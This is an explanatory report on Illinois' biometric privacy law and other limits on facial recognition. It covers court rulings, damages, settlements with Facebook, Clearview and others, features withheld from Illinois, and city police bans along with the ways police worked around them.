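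The court agreed with her by four votes to three. Wolak and Martinez describe the disagreement in *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*. The majority reasoned that the system had to capture her fingerprint every time, or it would have nothing to compare with the stored copy. The dissenters thought that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, and White Castle already had hers. The majority's reading fits the word "collect" well, but the dissenters had a reasonable point about the harm, since an employer learns little from the thousandth scan that it did not know after the first.

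The argument that allowed Cothron's case to proceed also multiplied the damages she could seek, because BIPA awards them "for each violation". An employee who clocks in and out by fingerprint resets the time limit every day, as the law firm Winston & Strawn (2023) pointed out, and suffers one violation on arriving and another on leaving. By February 2023, more than 1,600 BIPA suits had been filed, according to Vending Times' *Illinois court awards White Castle employee for biometrics privacy law violation* (2023).

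All three cases concerned fingerprints. The Act treats face scans the same way, so workers' lawsuits over time clocks helped make the law a much greater threat to companies that use facial recognition.

### The 2024 amendment

The court had suggested that the legislature clarify how damages should work. In July 2023, it refused White Castle's request to reconsider its ruling (Kays and Nasiri, 2023). The legislature then amended the law, effective August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits only one violation, for which the person can recover at most once.

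The amendment limits recovery for collection and disclosure separately, so the common description of it as one recovery per person is slightly too simple. An employee whose company collects a fingerprint without consent and sends it to an outside firm might recover twice, and might recover again if the company sends it to a second firm.

The amendment did not specify whether it covered lawsuits already filed. Federal trial judges had unanimously held that it did not, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). On April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, the federal appeals court for Illinois reversed three of those decisions and applied the limit to cases pending when the amendment took effect. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) summarizes the court's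 reasoning that the amendment changed what a winner could recover but not what counted as breaking the law.

*Clay* binds federal trial courts in Illinois but not the state's own courts, which have final authority over what an Illinois statute means. More cases may now go to state court. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* notes that the ruling may make judges reconsider whether federal courts can hear these suits. Federal courts can generally hear a class action under state law only if more than $5 million is at stake. If each person can recover $1,000 once, a class needs more than 5,000 people to exceed that amount.

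### What the scans were worth

Suppose a worker scans a fingerprint on arriving and leaving, 250 days a year, for the five years that *Tims* allows:

2 × 250 × 5 = 2,500 scans

If each scan is a negligent violation, the worker can claim $2.5 million. Under the amendment the same worker can claim $1,000 for the same conduct. The totals for a small business and for a workforce the size of White Castle's, which the company put at up to 9,500 current and former employees, are as follows:

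| Rule | 1 worker | 50 workers | 9,500 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each scan counts | $2.5 million | $125 million | $23.75 billion |
| One recovery per person | $1,000 | $50,000 | $9.5 million |

White Castle told the court that its damages might exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or roughly 1,800 violations each at the lower rate. The company had good reason to give a high figure, because it was arguing that the legislature could not have intended such a result. But its estimate is lower than the one in the table, and it looks plausible for a workforce in which many people presumably left within five years. If each scan also counted as an illegal disclosure, about 900 scans per employee would be enough to reach $17 billion.

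Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reports that the majority considered damages under BIPA discretionary, so a judge could award far less than the full sum. The amended figures can be too low. They double if White Castle is liable for disclosure as well as collection, and rise fivefold if its violations were reckless. Even if both apply, the total would be $95 million, less than one percent of the company's estimate.

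### The argument for private lawsuits

The argument for letting people sue has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators have too little staff and political support to police every company.
2. People whose data a company misuses can rarely prove a loss.
3. Fixed damages and legal fees make such claims worth bringing anyway.
4. Companies that expect these claims will therefore obey the law before anyone sues.

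Hartzog supports the claim about regulators by arguing that state attorneys general have many other responsibilities, and that even with unlimited time they lack the legal powers and political capital to extract large enough fines. His federal example is the $5 billion fine the Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019, after which the company's share price rose by 2%. That may only mean that investors had feared something worse. Stronger evidence against him came after he wrote, when the Texas attorney general obtained a $1.4 billion settlement over facial recognition from Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2024. A determined attorney general can evidently frighten a large company, but is less likely to pursue a tanning salon or a trucking firm. People have sued both kinds of business under BIPA.

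Few people dispute that privacy losses are hard to prove, but business groups have argued that someone with no loss should not be able to sue. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce, restaurant associations and the Internet Association filed briefs supporting Six Flags in *Rosenbach*. The court said that losing control of one's fingerprint is itself a "real and significant" injury.

Most of the controversy has been about the third premise, because fixed damages can make a claim worth far more than any harm the violation caused. White Castle called its exposure "annihilative liability", and the dissenters in *Cothron* warned that people could delay suing while their damages grew. State and national trade associations, which said their members employed more than 2.9 million people, supported the company's request for a rehearing in a brief on the website of the National Association of Manufacturers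 (2023). A coalition including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the court to reconsider its reading or, failing that, to explain how judges should use their discretion over damages.

The coalition's fallback request seems hard to fault. A judge's discretion protects a company only if the company can predict how the judge will use it, and even a small risk of losing $17 billion might make a company settle a weak case. Even some well-known plaintiffs' firms had publicly supported White Castle's position, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*.

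The majority reasoned that if only the first scan counted, a company that had already broken the law would have "little incentive to course correct". The amendment brings this problem back in a milder form. Once an employer has scanned its whole workforce without consent, scanning the same people again doesn't increase the fixed damages for collection. The employer still has some reason to stop, because each new employee adds another claim, a court can order it to change, and continuing after a warning might look reckless. For most employers, $1,000 per worker plus legal fees probably still costs more than a consent form.

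Private suits also depend on people being able to sue as a group, since few lawyers would take on a large company for a single $1,000 claim. Hartzog notes that people with privacy claims struggle to get courts to accept them as a class, and that many online terms of use require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit. A company may therefore be able to reduce the threat of lawsuits through its contracts without changing how it handles face data.

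The conclusion that companies will comply in advance is plausible but hard to test. In *Rosenbach* the court wrote that liability without proof of loss gives companies "the strongest possible incentive" to obey, and that compliance should be cheap. If so, the total of more than 1,600 lawsuits is a little surprising. But many of those suits concerned scans from before 2019, when companies could still hope that a violation without a loss would cost them nothing, and the count leaves out companies that quietly began asking for consent. Hartzog had at least one clear example of a company changing course. Clearview AI cited BIPA when it dropped its non-government customers in 2020.

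Hartzog considers the right to sue indispensable but doubts that obeying BIPA is enough. A company can comply by getting people to click "I agree" on a screen it designs. He argues that people lack the time to assess what they are signing and often cannot realistically refuse. The clearest case is a worker who must sign the release to keep the job, which the Act allows. The employer can then scan that worker's face every day without being liable for lack of consent.

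## What the lawsuits changed: Facebook, Clearview and features withheld from Illinois

By 2026 companies had agreed to pay more than $2.3 billion in six large settlements over biometric data, about nine-tenths of it from Facebook and its parent company, Meta. These amounts are a poor guide to how the lawsuits affected the use of facial recognition, because a company can pay and carry on as before. A lawsuit may also lead a company to change a practice, for example by asking for consent, or to withdraw the technology, at least in some places.

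Facebook did all of these things, but over so many years that it is hard to tell what caused what. Clearview AI stopped selling to private companies but kept its police customers. Several makers of home cameras offer face recognition in most of the United States but not in Illinois.

### What the companies paid

| Company | Who sued | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Private class | $650 million | 2021 |
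| Google | Private class | $100 million | 2022 |
| TikTok | Private class | $92 million | 2022 |
| Snap | Private class | $35 million | 2022 |
| Instagram (Meta) | Private class | $68.5 million | 2023 |
| Meta | State of Texas | $1.4 billion | 2024 |

In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), the federal appeals court for Illinois compared Clearview's class settlement with those of Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snap. *Meta BIPA Complaint* (Loevy, 2026), from a law firm suing Meta, lists the Instagram settlement and the one with Texas, which sued under its own biometric law. According to Loevy, the Texas settlement was the largest privacy settlement any state had obtained from a company.

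The size of a settlement depends partly on how many people are in the class and how much the company can afford. Facebook paid almost nineteen times as much as Snap, but that ratio doesn't measure how badly each company treated people. The amounts TikTok and Snap paid don't alone show whether their apps now handle faces differently. Google's case is a little clearer because the company withholds several face features from Illinois. It has also settled a Texas lawsuit over how Google Photos groups pictures by face, according to 9to5Google's *Google confirms ‘Ask Photos’ isn’t available in some states*.

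Counting lawsuits can mislead in the same way, because many BIPA suits concern employers' fingerprint time clocks. An employer that replaces its fingerprint clock with a punch card has changed its practice, but the change doesn't protect anyone from facial recognition.

Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlement values to fall now that a federal appeals court has applied the 2024 limit on damages to older cases. The limit should help employers with time clocks the most, and it does much less for a company whose app scans millions of people.

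In June 2026 a federal judge let iPhone users sue Apple as three classes over facial recognition in the Photos app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). The appeals court then declined to hear Apple's challenge. Apple could owe up to $32.5 billion, according to Young (2026) in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That would cover 6.5 million people at $5,000 each, the rate for reckless or intentional violations. In October the judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial or a settlement, according to Holland (2026) in *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*.

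In August 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung by its phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Apple had won *Barnett* on similar grounds, but a company can't count on that argument to end every case.

### Facebook's photo tagging

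Facebook's software made templates of users' faces and compared them with the faces in newly uploaded photos. It could then suggest whom to tag, or tell users that they appeared in someone else's photo. In 2015 Illinois users sued, alleging that Facebook had made their templates without the consent BIPA requires. Facebook argued that the users had suffered no concrete injury, but the court let the case proceed in *Patel v. Facebook* in 2019. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million, and a federal court approved the settlement in February 2021.

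Facebook kept the system running for another eight months, then announced on November 2, 2021, that it would shut it down and delete more than a billion face templates. By then the system recognized only people who had opted in, and Facebook held no templates for anyone who had the setting turned off. This was much closer to what BIPA requires than Facebook's earlier practice of making templates without permission.

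In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), the company's vice president of artificial intelligence, attributed the shutdown to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention a lawsuit.

The shutdown was voluntary in the sense that no court had ordered it and BIPA would have let Facebook continue with proper consent. But it came so soon after a $650 million settlement that it would be odd to call it a free choice. JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021) linked the two in its headline. Pesenti's complaint about unclear rules may also have been partly about legal risk, since a company that doesn't know what the law requires can't easily predict what the next lawsuit will cost.

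The main problem with this explanation is the scale of the shutdown. Fewer than 13 million people live in Illinois, but Facebook deleted the templates of more than a billion people. If Illinois had been its only worry, it could have switched the feature off just there. It may have expected other states to sue, but Texas didn't do so until 2022, after the shutdown, so at most the prospect of that suit could have influenced the decision.

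Publicity explains the worldwide scope of Facebook's shutdown better than the lawsuits do. AP's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021) linked the announcement to growing concern about governments and police misusing the technology. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced their own limits the year before. Facebook's parent company had also just renamed itself Meta, which made it a convenient time to drop an old controversy.

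The business cost was probably modest. Users could still tag their friends by hand. Facebook's automatic descriptions for blind users had named people in only about 4% of photos, though losing those names mattered to the people who relied on them. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the feature, but probably few would leave the site over its removal. JURIST reported that the company also kept DeepFace, the recognition software it had developed.

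All three causes probably contributed. The lawsuit had made a convenience feature expensive, and the publicity had made it embarrassing in places where Illinois law did not apply. Facebook could drop the feature and keep the technology behind it. There is no good evidence that Facebook would have dropped the feature if nobody had sued.

### Face matching returns

Pesenti had described a move away from "broad identification" and toward checking that people are who they claim to be. Facebook still wanted to use facial recognition to unlock accounts and prevent fraud.

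In October 2024, three months after agreeing to pay Texas, Meta began testing two uses of facial recognition, described in its *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024). In one, when Meta's systems flagged an advertisement as a possible scam using a celebrity's picture, they compared the faces in it with the celebrity's profile photos. In the other, a user who had lost access to an account could upload a video selfie for comparison with the account's pictures. Meta said it deleted the face data immediately after each comparison. Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024) called this the first major expansion of Meta's facial recognition since the 2021 shutdown.

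The tests fit the exceptions Meta had announced in 2021, so calling them a broken promise would be unfair. The law also limited where Meta ran them. According to Biometric Update's *Meta reboots Facebook face biometrics to combat celeb bait ads*, Meta left out Illinois, Texas, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. It launched the tools in the three foreign markets in March 2025, after talks with regulators. In the first tests, Meta enrolled public figures in the scam protection and let them opt out, but in Britain and the European Union they had to opt in.

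Meta says that by September 2025 the scheme covered nearly 500,000 public figures, and that in testing, expanding facial recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it could detect and remove. It also says that user reports of such ads, as a share of all ads shown, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. Meta had introduced several measures at once, so the whole fall can't be attributed to facial recognition. Better scam detection is still a benefit that a stricter law could delay or prevent.

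The uses have since widened. Meta's help page *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* states that the company may also match faces to find content that breaks its rules on violent events or child sexual exploitation. Looking for a known attacker in other people's uploads is identification, which goes beyond checking that an account's owner is who they claim to be, though few people would object to the aim. Meta may also briefly process the faces of bystanders in these images, but it says it doesn't try to identify them and deletes their data after the comparison. BIPA requires consent before collection, so prompt deletion might not be a sufficient defense in Illinois.

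### NameTag

Meta was meanwhile working on a feature much closer to what it had given up. In February 2026 The New York Times reported on an internal memo about adding facial recognition to Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera in the frame. The feature, which Meta called NameTag, would let wearers identify people in front of them and get information about those people through Meta's AI assistant. Engineers considered at least one version that would recognize only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026).

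WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported on June 4, 2026, that code for the feature was already on millions of phones. Meta had added it over several updates to Meta AI, the glasses' companion app, while saying publicly that it was still "thinking through" facial recognition. The feature was still unreleased that day (Campbell, 2026, *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature in Meta's AI*). If Meta had switched it on, the software would have turned faces captured by the glasses into templates, compared them with templates stored on the wearer's phone, and alerted the wearer to a match. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that the system also stored unrecognized faces on the phone.

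This design was partly foreseeable, because in 2021 Pesenti had praised recognition that runs on people's own devices and said Meta would explore it for future products. He had also promised that the company would "continue to be public about intended use". Sending the dormant code to more than 50 million phones without an announcement was hardly in the spirit of that promise, although Meta could argue that dormant code doesn't count as a use.

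The day after WIRED's report, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition components. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, told WIRED that the feature was purely exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). According to The Next Web, Meta denied that the timing was related to the report and said it had made no decision about facial recognition.

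The timing makes that denial hard to believe. It also makes NameTag better evidence that publicity works than the 2021 shutdown, which followed six years of litigation. Publicity and legal risk are still difficult to separate, because lawyers can find possible cases in the same articles that embarrass a company, and Meta had already paid more than $2 billion over biometric data. Removing the code was also very easy. Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* describes a single app update, and another update could restore the code.

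On September 4, 2026, a parent from Illinois, a parent from California and their children filed a proposed class action in federal court in Illinois, their lawyers announced (Wexler Boley & Elgersma, 2026). They accuse Meta of using Facebook and Instagram pictures to build facial recognition and generative AI systems without consent, and they seek BIPA's fixed damages. Meta told WIRED that the suit was "without merit" (The A.V. Club, *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*).

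The claims about NameTag itself may be difficult to prove. Meta never activated the feature, so the families may struggle to show that it made a template of anybody. Meta could also point out that the templates would have been on users' phones. However, the database on the phone was set up to receive updates from Meta, so the families could argue that the company had some control over it. Their claim that Meta trained AI models on children's photos does not depend on NameTag having been switched on.

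### Clearview keeps the police

People sued Clearview in several courts after The New York Times described its business in January 2020. Its customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage, and the department store Macy's was also sued. The ACLU brought a separate case in an Illinois court.

The ACLU's case ended in May 2022 with a settlement under which a permanent injunction bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. It could go on selling to police, apart from some limits specific to Illinois.

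Clearview had already said in 2020 that it was dropping its non-government customers. The settlement made that change enforceable, because a court can punish Clearview for breaking the injunction. The vendors' 2020 pauses were not enforceable in this way.

Hamilton wrote that since the ACLU settlement, at the latest, Clearview's only customers have been government agencies and their contractors. The lawsuit therefore kept a powerful search tool away from shops and private investigators but left it with the users most of the 2020 campaigns were about. This outcome follows quite closely from BIPA's exemptions for government. People in other states also benefited, because the injunction covers private customers across the country.

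The class actions sought money for everyone in the database. A judicial panel combined eleven cases in Chicago, and the parties began negotiating in 2022. The first round failed because Clearview couldn't make a large payment, and the retired judge who mediated said it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* quotes a court memo saying Clearview's government contracts had "dried up during the litigation". The lawsuits seem to have hurt its business before it had paid the class anything.

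The parties then agreed that Clearview would pay the class a share of the company's value. If Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake as of September 2023, though later investments could dilute it. The court's settlement master, another retired judge, could instead sell that stake or, by September 30, 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

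The lawyers for the class valued the stake at about $51.75 million, based on a company valuation of $225 million in January 2024. People in Illinois would get ten shares each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everybody else one. To see what that might mean, suppose that 100,000 people in Illinois, 200,000 in the other three states and a million elsewhere took part:

100,000 × 10 + 200,000 × 5 + 1,000,000 × 1 = 3,000,000 shares

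$51.75 million ÷ 3,000,000 = $17.25 per share

An Illinois resident would get $172.50, a Californian $86.25 and someone in Ohio $17.25, all before legal fees. These amounts are based on invented numbers of participants, but even the Illinois payment would be far below BIPA's minimum of $1,000.

None of the eight original class representatives agreed to these terms. The lead lawyers told the court that the representatives' own attorneys had variously wanted an injunction with no money for the class, litigation until Clearview went bankrupt, or claims against Clearview's customers. These approaches could have changed Clearview's practices, closed the company or made its customers more cautious. The lead lawyers replaced the representatives with four others and pursued money instead.

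The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025. Two class members, represented by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them, partly because the deal contained no injunction, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Illinois, whose residents had the best terms, was not one of those states.

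On July 13, 2026, the appeals court canceled the approval on procedural grounds. Everyone who had represented the class belonged to one of the four favored state groups, so nobody had represented only the people who would get a single share. Because of this, the court could not tell whether the ten-to-one ratio was fair. It sent the case back to the trial court, where the parties may negotiate a similar settlement or a quite different one, or continue litigating.

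### When victims own part of the defendant

The appeals court also dealt with the objection that had attracted the most attention, which was that the class gets more money if Clearview grows, so its members would profit from the searches they had complained about. The objectors called this "fundamentally unfair". In the law review article *Injury Equity*, Schaack (2025) had criticized the arrangement for turning victims into shareholders.

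The class members would get a payment tied to Clearview's value but no say in how it is run, so calling them shareholders is slightly misleading. A member who wanted Clearview to stop searching faces could not vote for that, and their own payment would shrink if it happened. The class's lawyers would be paid only when the class was, so they also had a reason to want Clearview to prosper. The mediator worried that too large a stake would scare off the investors Clearview needed "to survive and to thrive".

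The argument for the deal is that class members might otherwise have received nothing. If they had won at trial and Clearview had gone bankrupt, they would have had to wait behind other creditors. Bankruptcy might not have stopped the searches either, because another company could have bought the database. The class's 23% stake at least costs the founders something, because it reduces the value of their own holding.

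Hamilton accepted most of this defense. The objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated, and he thought its future was a matter for legislatures. He also noted that BIPA could not support a nationwide injunction, because only the Illinois group had sued under it. He thought an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, since Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement. He was interested in one of Schaack's suggestions, a market where class members could sell each other their shares. People with what she called "moral queasiness" could then take cash immediately, although someone else would still profit from Clearview's growth.

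The court was probably right that the class could not have got much more from a company with so little money. But the case shows a weakness in using damages to restrain new technology. BIPA's fixed damages deter companies like Meta and Apple because they have a lot to lose. A start-up with few assets can put billions of faces in a database, offer its victims a share of the proceeds and keep operating. The ACLU's settlement gave the people in the database no share of Clearview's future growth, but it did more than the class settlement to limit what the company could do.

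### Features switched off in Illinois

The clearest sign of BIPA's effect is on product help pages, which show features withheld from Illinois. Such geographic carve-outs, in which a company switches a feature off only where the law makes it costly, are useful evidence because the company and the product are the same on both sides of a state line. Better software or a change in public opinion therefore can't explain the difference.

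Ring's *Familiar Faces* describes a feature that lets Amazon's Ring doorbells announce visitors by name. Ring doesn't offer it in Illinois, Texas, Portland or Quebec, "due to specific legislation". Google doesn't offer a similar feature on Nest cameras used in Illinois, according to its *Learn about familiar face detection*, and *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* describes this as a precaution. The camera maker Wyze bars its version, Friendly Faces, in Illinois and limits it in ten other places. In Illinois, Google's Clips camera could not analyze pictures from Google Photos, and 9to5Google reports that the company's newer tool for editing photos by describing the changes is unavailable in Illinois and Texas.

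| Feature | Not offered in | Limited in |
|---|---|---|
| Ring Familiar Faces | Illinois, Texas, Portland, Quebec | |
| Google Nest familiar face alerts | Illinois | |
| Wyze Friendly Faces | Illinois | Texas, Oregon, California and seven other places |
| Google Clips analysis of Google Photos | Illinois | |
| Google Photos editing by request | Illinois, Texas | |

Every row includes Illinois, but fewer include Texas, where only the attorney general can sue under the biometric law. Five rows are a small sample, but they fit the idea that companies worry most about laws that let individuals sue. Portland differs from both states because its ordinance restricts private businesses as well as the city itself.

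Doorbell cameras show why consent is hard to get. When Ring's Familiar Faces feature is on and a visitor's face is clearly visible, the camera adds that person to a library of new faces, even if the owner never names them. Ring deletes the entry after 30 days if the camera doesn't recognize the person again. A homeowner can ask relatives for permission, but is unlikely to get a signed release from a courier before they reach the door. Where the feature is available, Ring tells owners to check whether the law requires their visitors' consent. The digital rights group EFF saw the decision to withhold the feature from Illinois and Texas as a strong sign that it could not survive legal scrutiny there.

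That may be too strong. A company can avoid a state because it expects to lose in court, or because defending a case it might win would cost more than the feature earns there. Google's wording suggests caution more than an admission. Newer Nest cameras store face data on the device, which might give Google some of the defense that worked for Samsung, yet Google still excludes Illinois. Google confirmed that the photo editor was unavailable in both states, but 9to5Google's explanation, that the tool relies on grouping faces, is partly a guess.

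Carve-outs deprive the people they protect of useful features. Someone in Chicago who wants help editing holiday pictures loses it because of a law about biometric data. A blind resident might lose a doorbell that could tell them who was outside. A courier who crosses into Indiana can still have his face scanned at a house there, and the company can keep improving the product in that state. Illinois and Texas together have only about an eighth of the country's population, so a company can leave out both and still have a large market.

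Hamilton notes that Clearview extended its opt-out program to other states besides Illinois, including California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there, when new biometric privacy laws required it. Residents of those states are better off than if they had relied on Illinois, but their own legislatures had to pass laws to get that result.

There is little evidence on BIPA's wider effect. Help pages show where companies withhold a feature, but not how many people would have used it or whether they bought a different camera. Settlements don't show how many employers gave up fingerprint clocks, or how many investors avoided face recognition start-ups because of legal risk. A good study would compare purchases, job advertisements or investment in Illinois with those in similar states before and after *Rosenbach* made suing easier in 2019. It would also need to count sales to police separately,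 since Clearview's experience suggests that a company under legal pressure may come to depend more on those sales.

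## City bans and what police did next

The Illinois law exempts police, and the vendors' pauses left police with plenty of other suppliers. Some cities restricted police use directly through local bans, which are city or county ordinances that forbid some or all uses of a technology. San Francisco passed the first in May 2019. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the ordinance to a 2014 incident in which a license plate reader wrongly flagged Denise Green's car as stolen and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint.

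Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland passed bans the same year. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never seen communities put a moratorium on a surveillance technology. They usually argued about a new tool for a while and then adopted it with promises of oversight.

### What the rules forbid

Local rules on facial recognition come in four main kinds, and only the first two are bans:

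- A ban on use by city agencies binds the police and other departments but nobody else. San Francisco's ordinance is of this kind, with limited exceptions.
- A ban can also reach private businesses. Portland, Oregon, passed one in September 2020 that covers restaurants, shops and other places open to the public, and it lets people sue a business that breaks it.
- An approval rule lets an agency use a technology once elected officials agree. According to the San Francisco Police Department, the city applies such a rule to its other surveillance tools, each of which needs a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors. Atlanta's council was debating a similar rule in November 2026, with public comment or a full council vote before police deploy "high-impact" technology (Llerena (2026), in *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*).
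- A warrant rule makes police get a judge's approval before they search. New Orleans nearly adopted one in August 2022. The council dropped it after the city's criminal court judges objected that they needed to understand the technology better first, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

Portland's ban drew the most opposition from business. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, and that the Portland Business Alliance wanted exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The city granted one exception, for uses that a business or agency needs to comply with the law.

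About 18 US cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities did so in 2021, but none followed in 2022 or the first half of 2023 (Biometric Update, *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*). By May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans in 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont (Biometric Update, *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*). That is slightly below the earlier total of about 23, perhaps because New Orleans had repealed its ban in the meantime. Milwaukee's police halted their own use in February 2026, but prosecutors there were still pursuing cases in which officers had used it earlier (Blake, 2026, *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present*).

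### Which police forces were using it

San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the city banned it. It is harder to tell whether police in other cities were, because official denials can be wrong. Boston's government said its police had never used the technology, but public records obtained by the ACLU showed that Boston detectives had. In *Facing the Facts*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, Taliaferro (2025) used those records to check other Massachusetts cities. Any police department in the state could ask the transportation department to compare a photograph with its database of ID holders. Of the eight Massachusetts cities that passed bans, four (Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville) had made such requests. The other four (Easthampton, Northampton, Springfield and Worcester) had no reported use.

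For years, New Orleans also denied using the technology. It passed its ban in December 2020, a month after local reporters revealed that the police had been running searches (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). The police superintendent apparently hadn't known about the searches.

### Asking someone else to search

In 2021 The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials believed that police could still use the results of somebody else's search:

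| City | Whose results police could use, according to officials or the ordinance |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Other government bodies |
| Boston | Other agencies |
| Alameda, California | Other agencies, such as the FBI during a crime spree |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Other agencies and businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Other police forces, but not businesses |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | Other agencies and businesses |

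Some of these gaps were deliberate. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and programs that another government entity operates. When the council passed it, Councilman Ricky Burgess told his colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, and he called the bill "window dressing". It is less clear that Northampton's ban has a gap. The city's police chief thought she could accept outside results, but Chad Marlow of the ACLU pointed out that the ban forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and has no exceptions.

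Closing loopholes in a ban's text does not ensure that police will follow it. MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked outside agencies to run searches that the police departments' own rules prohibited. San Francisco police made at least five such requests, in cases including a robbery and a stabbing, and none produced a match. A department spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance and that nobody had authorized them. The city did not penalize the department.

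Austin's ban, passed in June 2020, covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as its use. An exception for imminent danger requires the city manager's approval. Austin officers nevertheless received at least 13 sets of results from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who had a Clearview subscription. The Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of those sets. Some of the searches appear to have worked. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" about a man whom prosecutors later charged with aggravated assault. Clearview prohibited customers from sharing access to its software, but the Leander officer who ran most of the searches could paste the pictures into an email.

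These numbers are lower bounds, because a records request is less likely to turn up phone calls and text messages, but they are still quite low. The explicit requests came between May 2022 and January 2024. If the other results date from the same period, Austin's police were getting fewer than eight known searches a year. Nobody has published a count from before the ban, so we can't tell whether the ban ended most of Austin's use or only moved a small amount of it to Leander.

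A police force can also receive a match it didn't request. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a bulletin with a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the picture through face matching software and sent back a name. The police said several officers had already recognized him. Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, later claimed that the department commonly used such bulletins to get searches without asking for them. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The center's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that it searches whenever it receives an identification request and is not subject to San Francisco's ban. It would be hard to write an ordinance that stops this, because a city can't forbid another agency to answer, and a detective can't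 easily disregard a name after reading it.

### Federal agents in cities with bans

Portland's exception for legal duties acknowledges that a city can't bind federal agencies, and it covers Customs and Border Protection at the airport.

By June 2026 some local police also had access to ICE's face-scanning app (Anderson, 2026). An officer with the app would not need to email a suburb's police to request a search. Austin's resolution would seem to rule out the app, because it covers any use by a city employee. Pittsburgh exempts programs operated by other government entities, which let its police keep using the state's system in 2020. An officer there might argue that the exemption also covers ICE's app, which could give city police access to a much larger federal system.

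### Virginia and New Orleans reverse course

In July 2022 Virginia ended its ban on local police use of facial recognition, a year after approving it. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) attributed the retreat to a surge in crime and more lobbying by the technology's developers. According to Governing, Virginia planned to study how well the technology worked and whether it discriminated, and to reconsider its law in 2025.

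New Orleans repealed its ban the same month, by four votes to two. Violent crime had risen sharply, and the police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. A coalition of more than a hundred businesses and community groups was asking for the repeal, as was the district attorney, Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban when he was on the council. The police could not say how useful the technology had been before 2020 because they had not kept track.

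The council then passed a second ordinance, in August 2022, that required the police to report each request, including the officer, the crime, the suspect's race and the result. Ng (2023), in *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’*, wrote that no city had done this before. The reports provided unusually good evidence about what the repeal had achieved.

From October 2022 to July 2023, New Orleans police made 15 requests for facial recognition searches. One was canceled and one broke the rules. The 13 searches that went ahead gave possible identities in five cases and led to no arrests, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). The council's consultant classed two of the five as bad matches. In a third case, the police arrested somebody else and noted that the man the software had matched wasn't in the area at the time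 of the killing. The other two cases were still open.

In Ng's count, which covers a slightly longer period, the police had run 15 searches by September 2023, all but one for Black suspects. Nine searches found nobody, and three of the six matches were wrong. The first arrest came that September.

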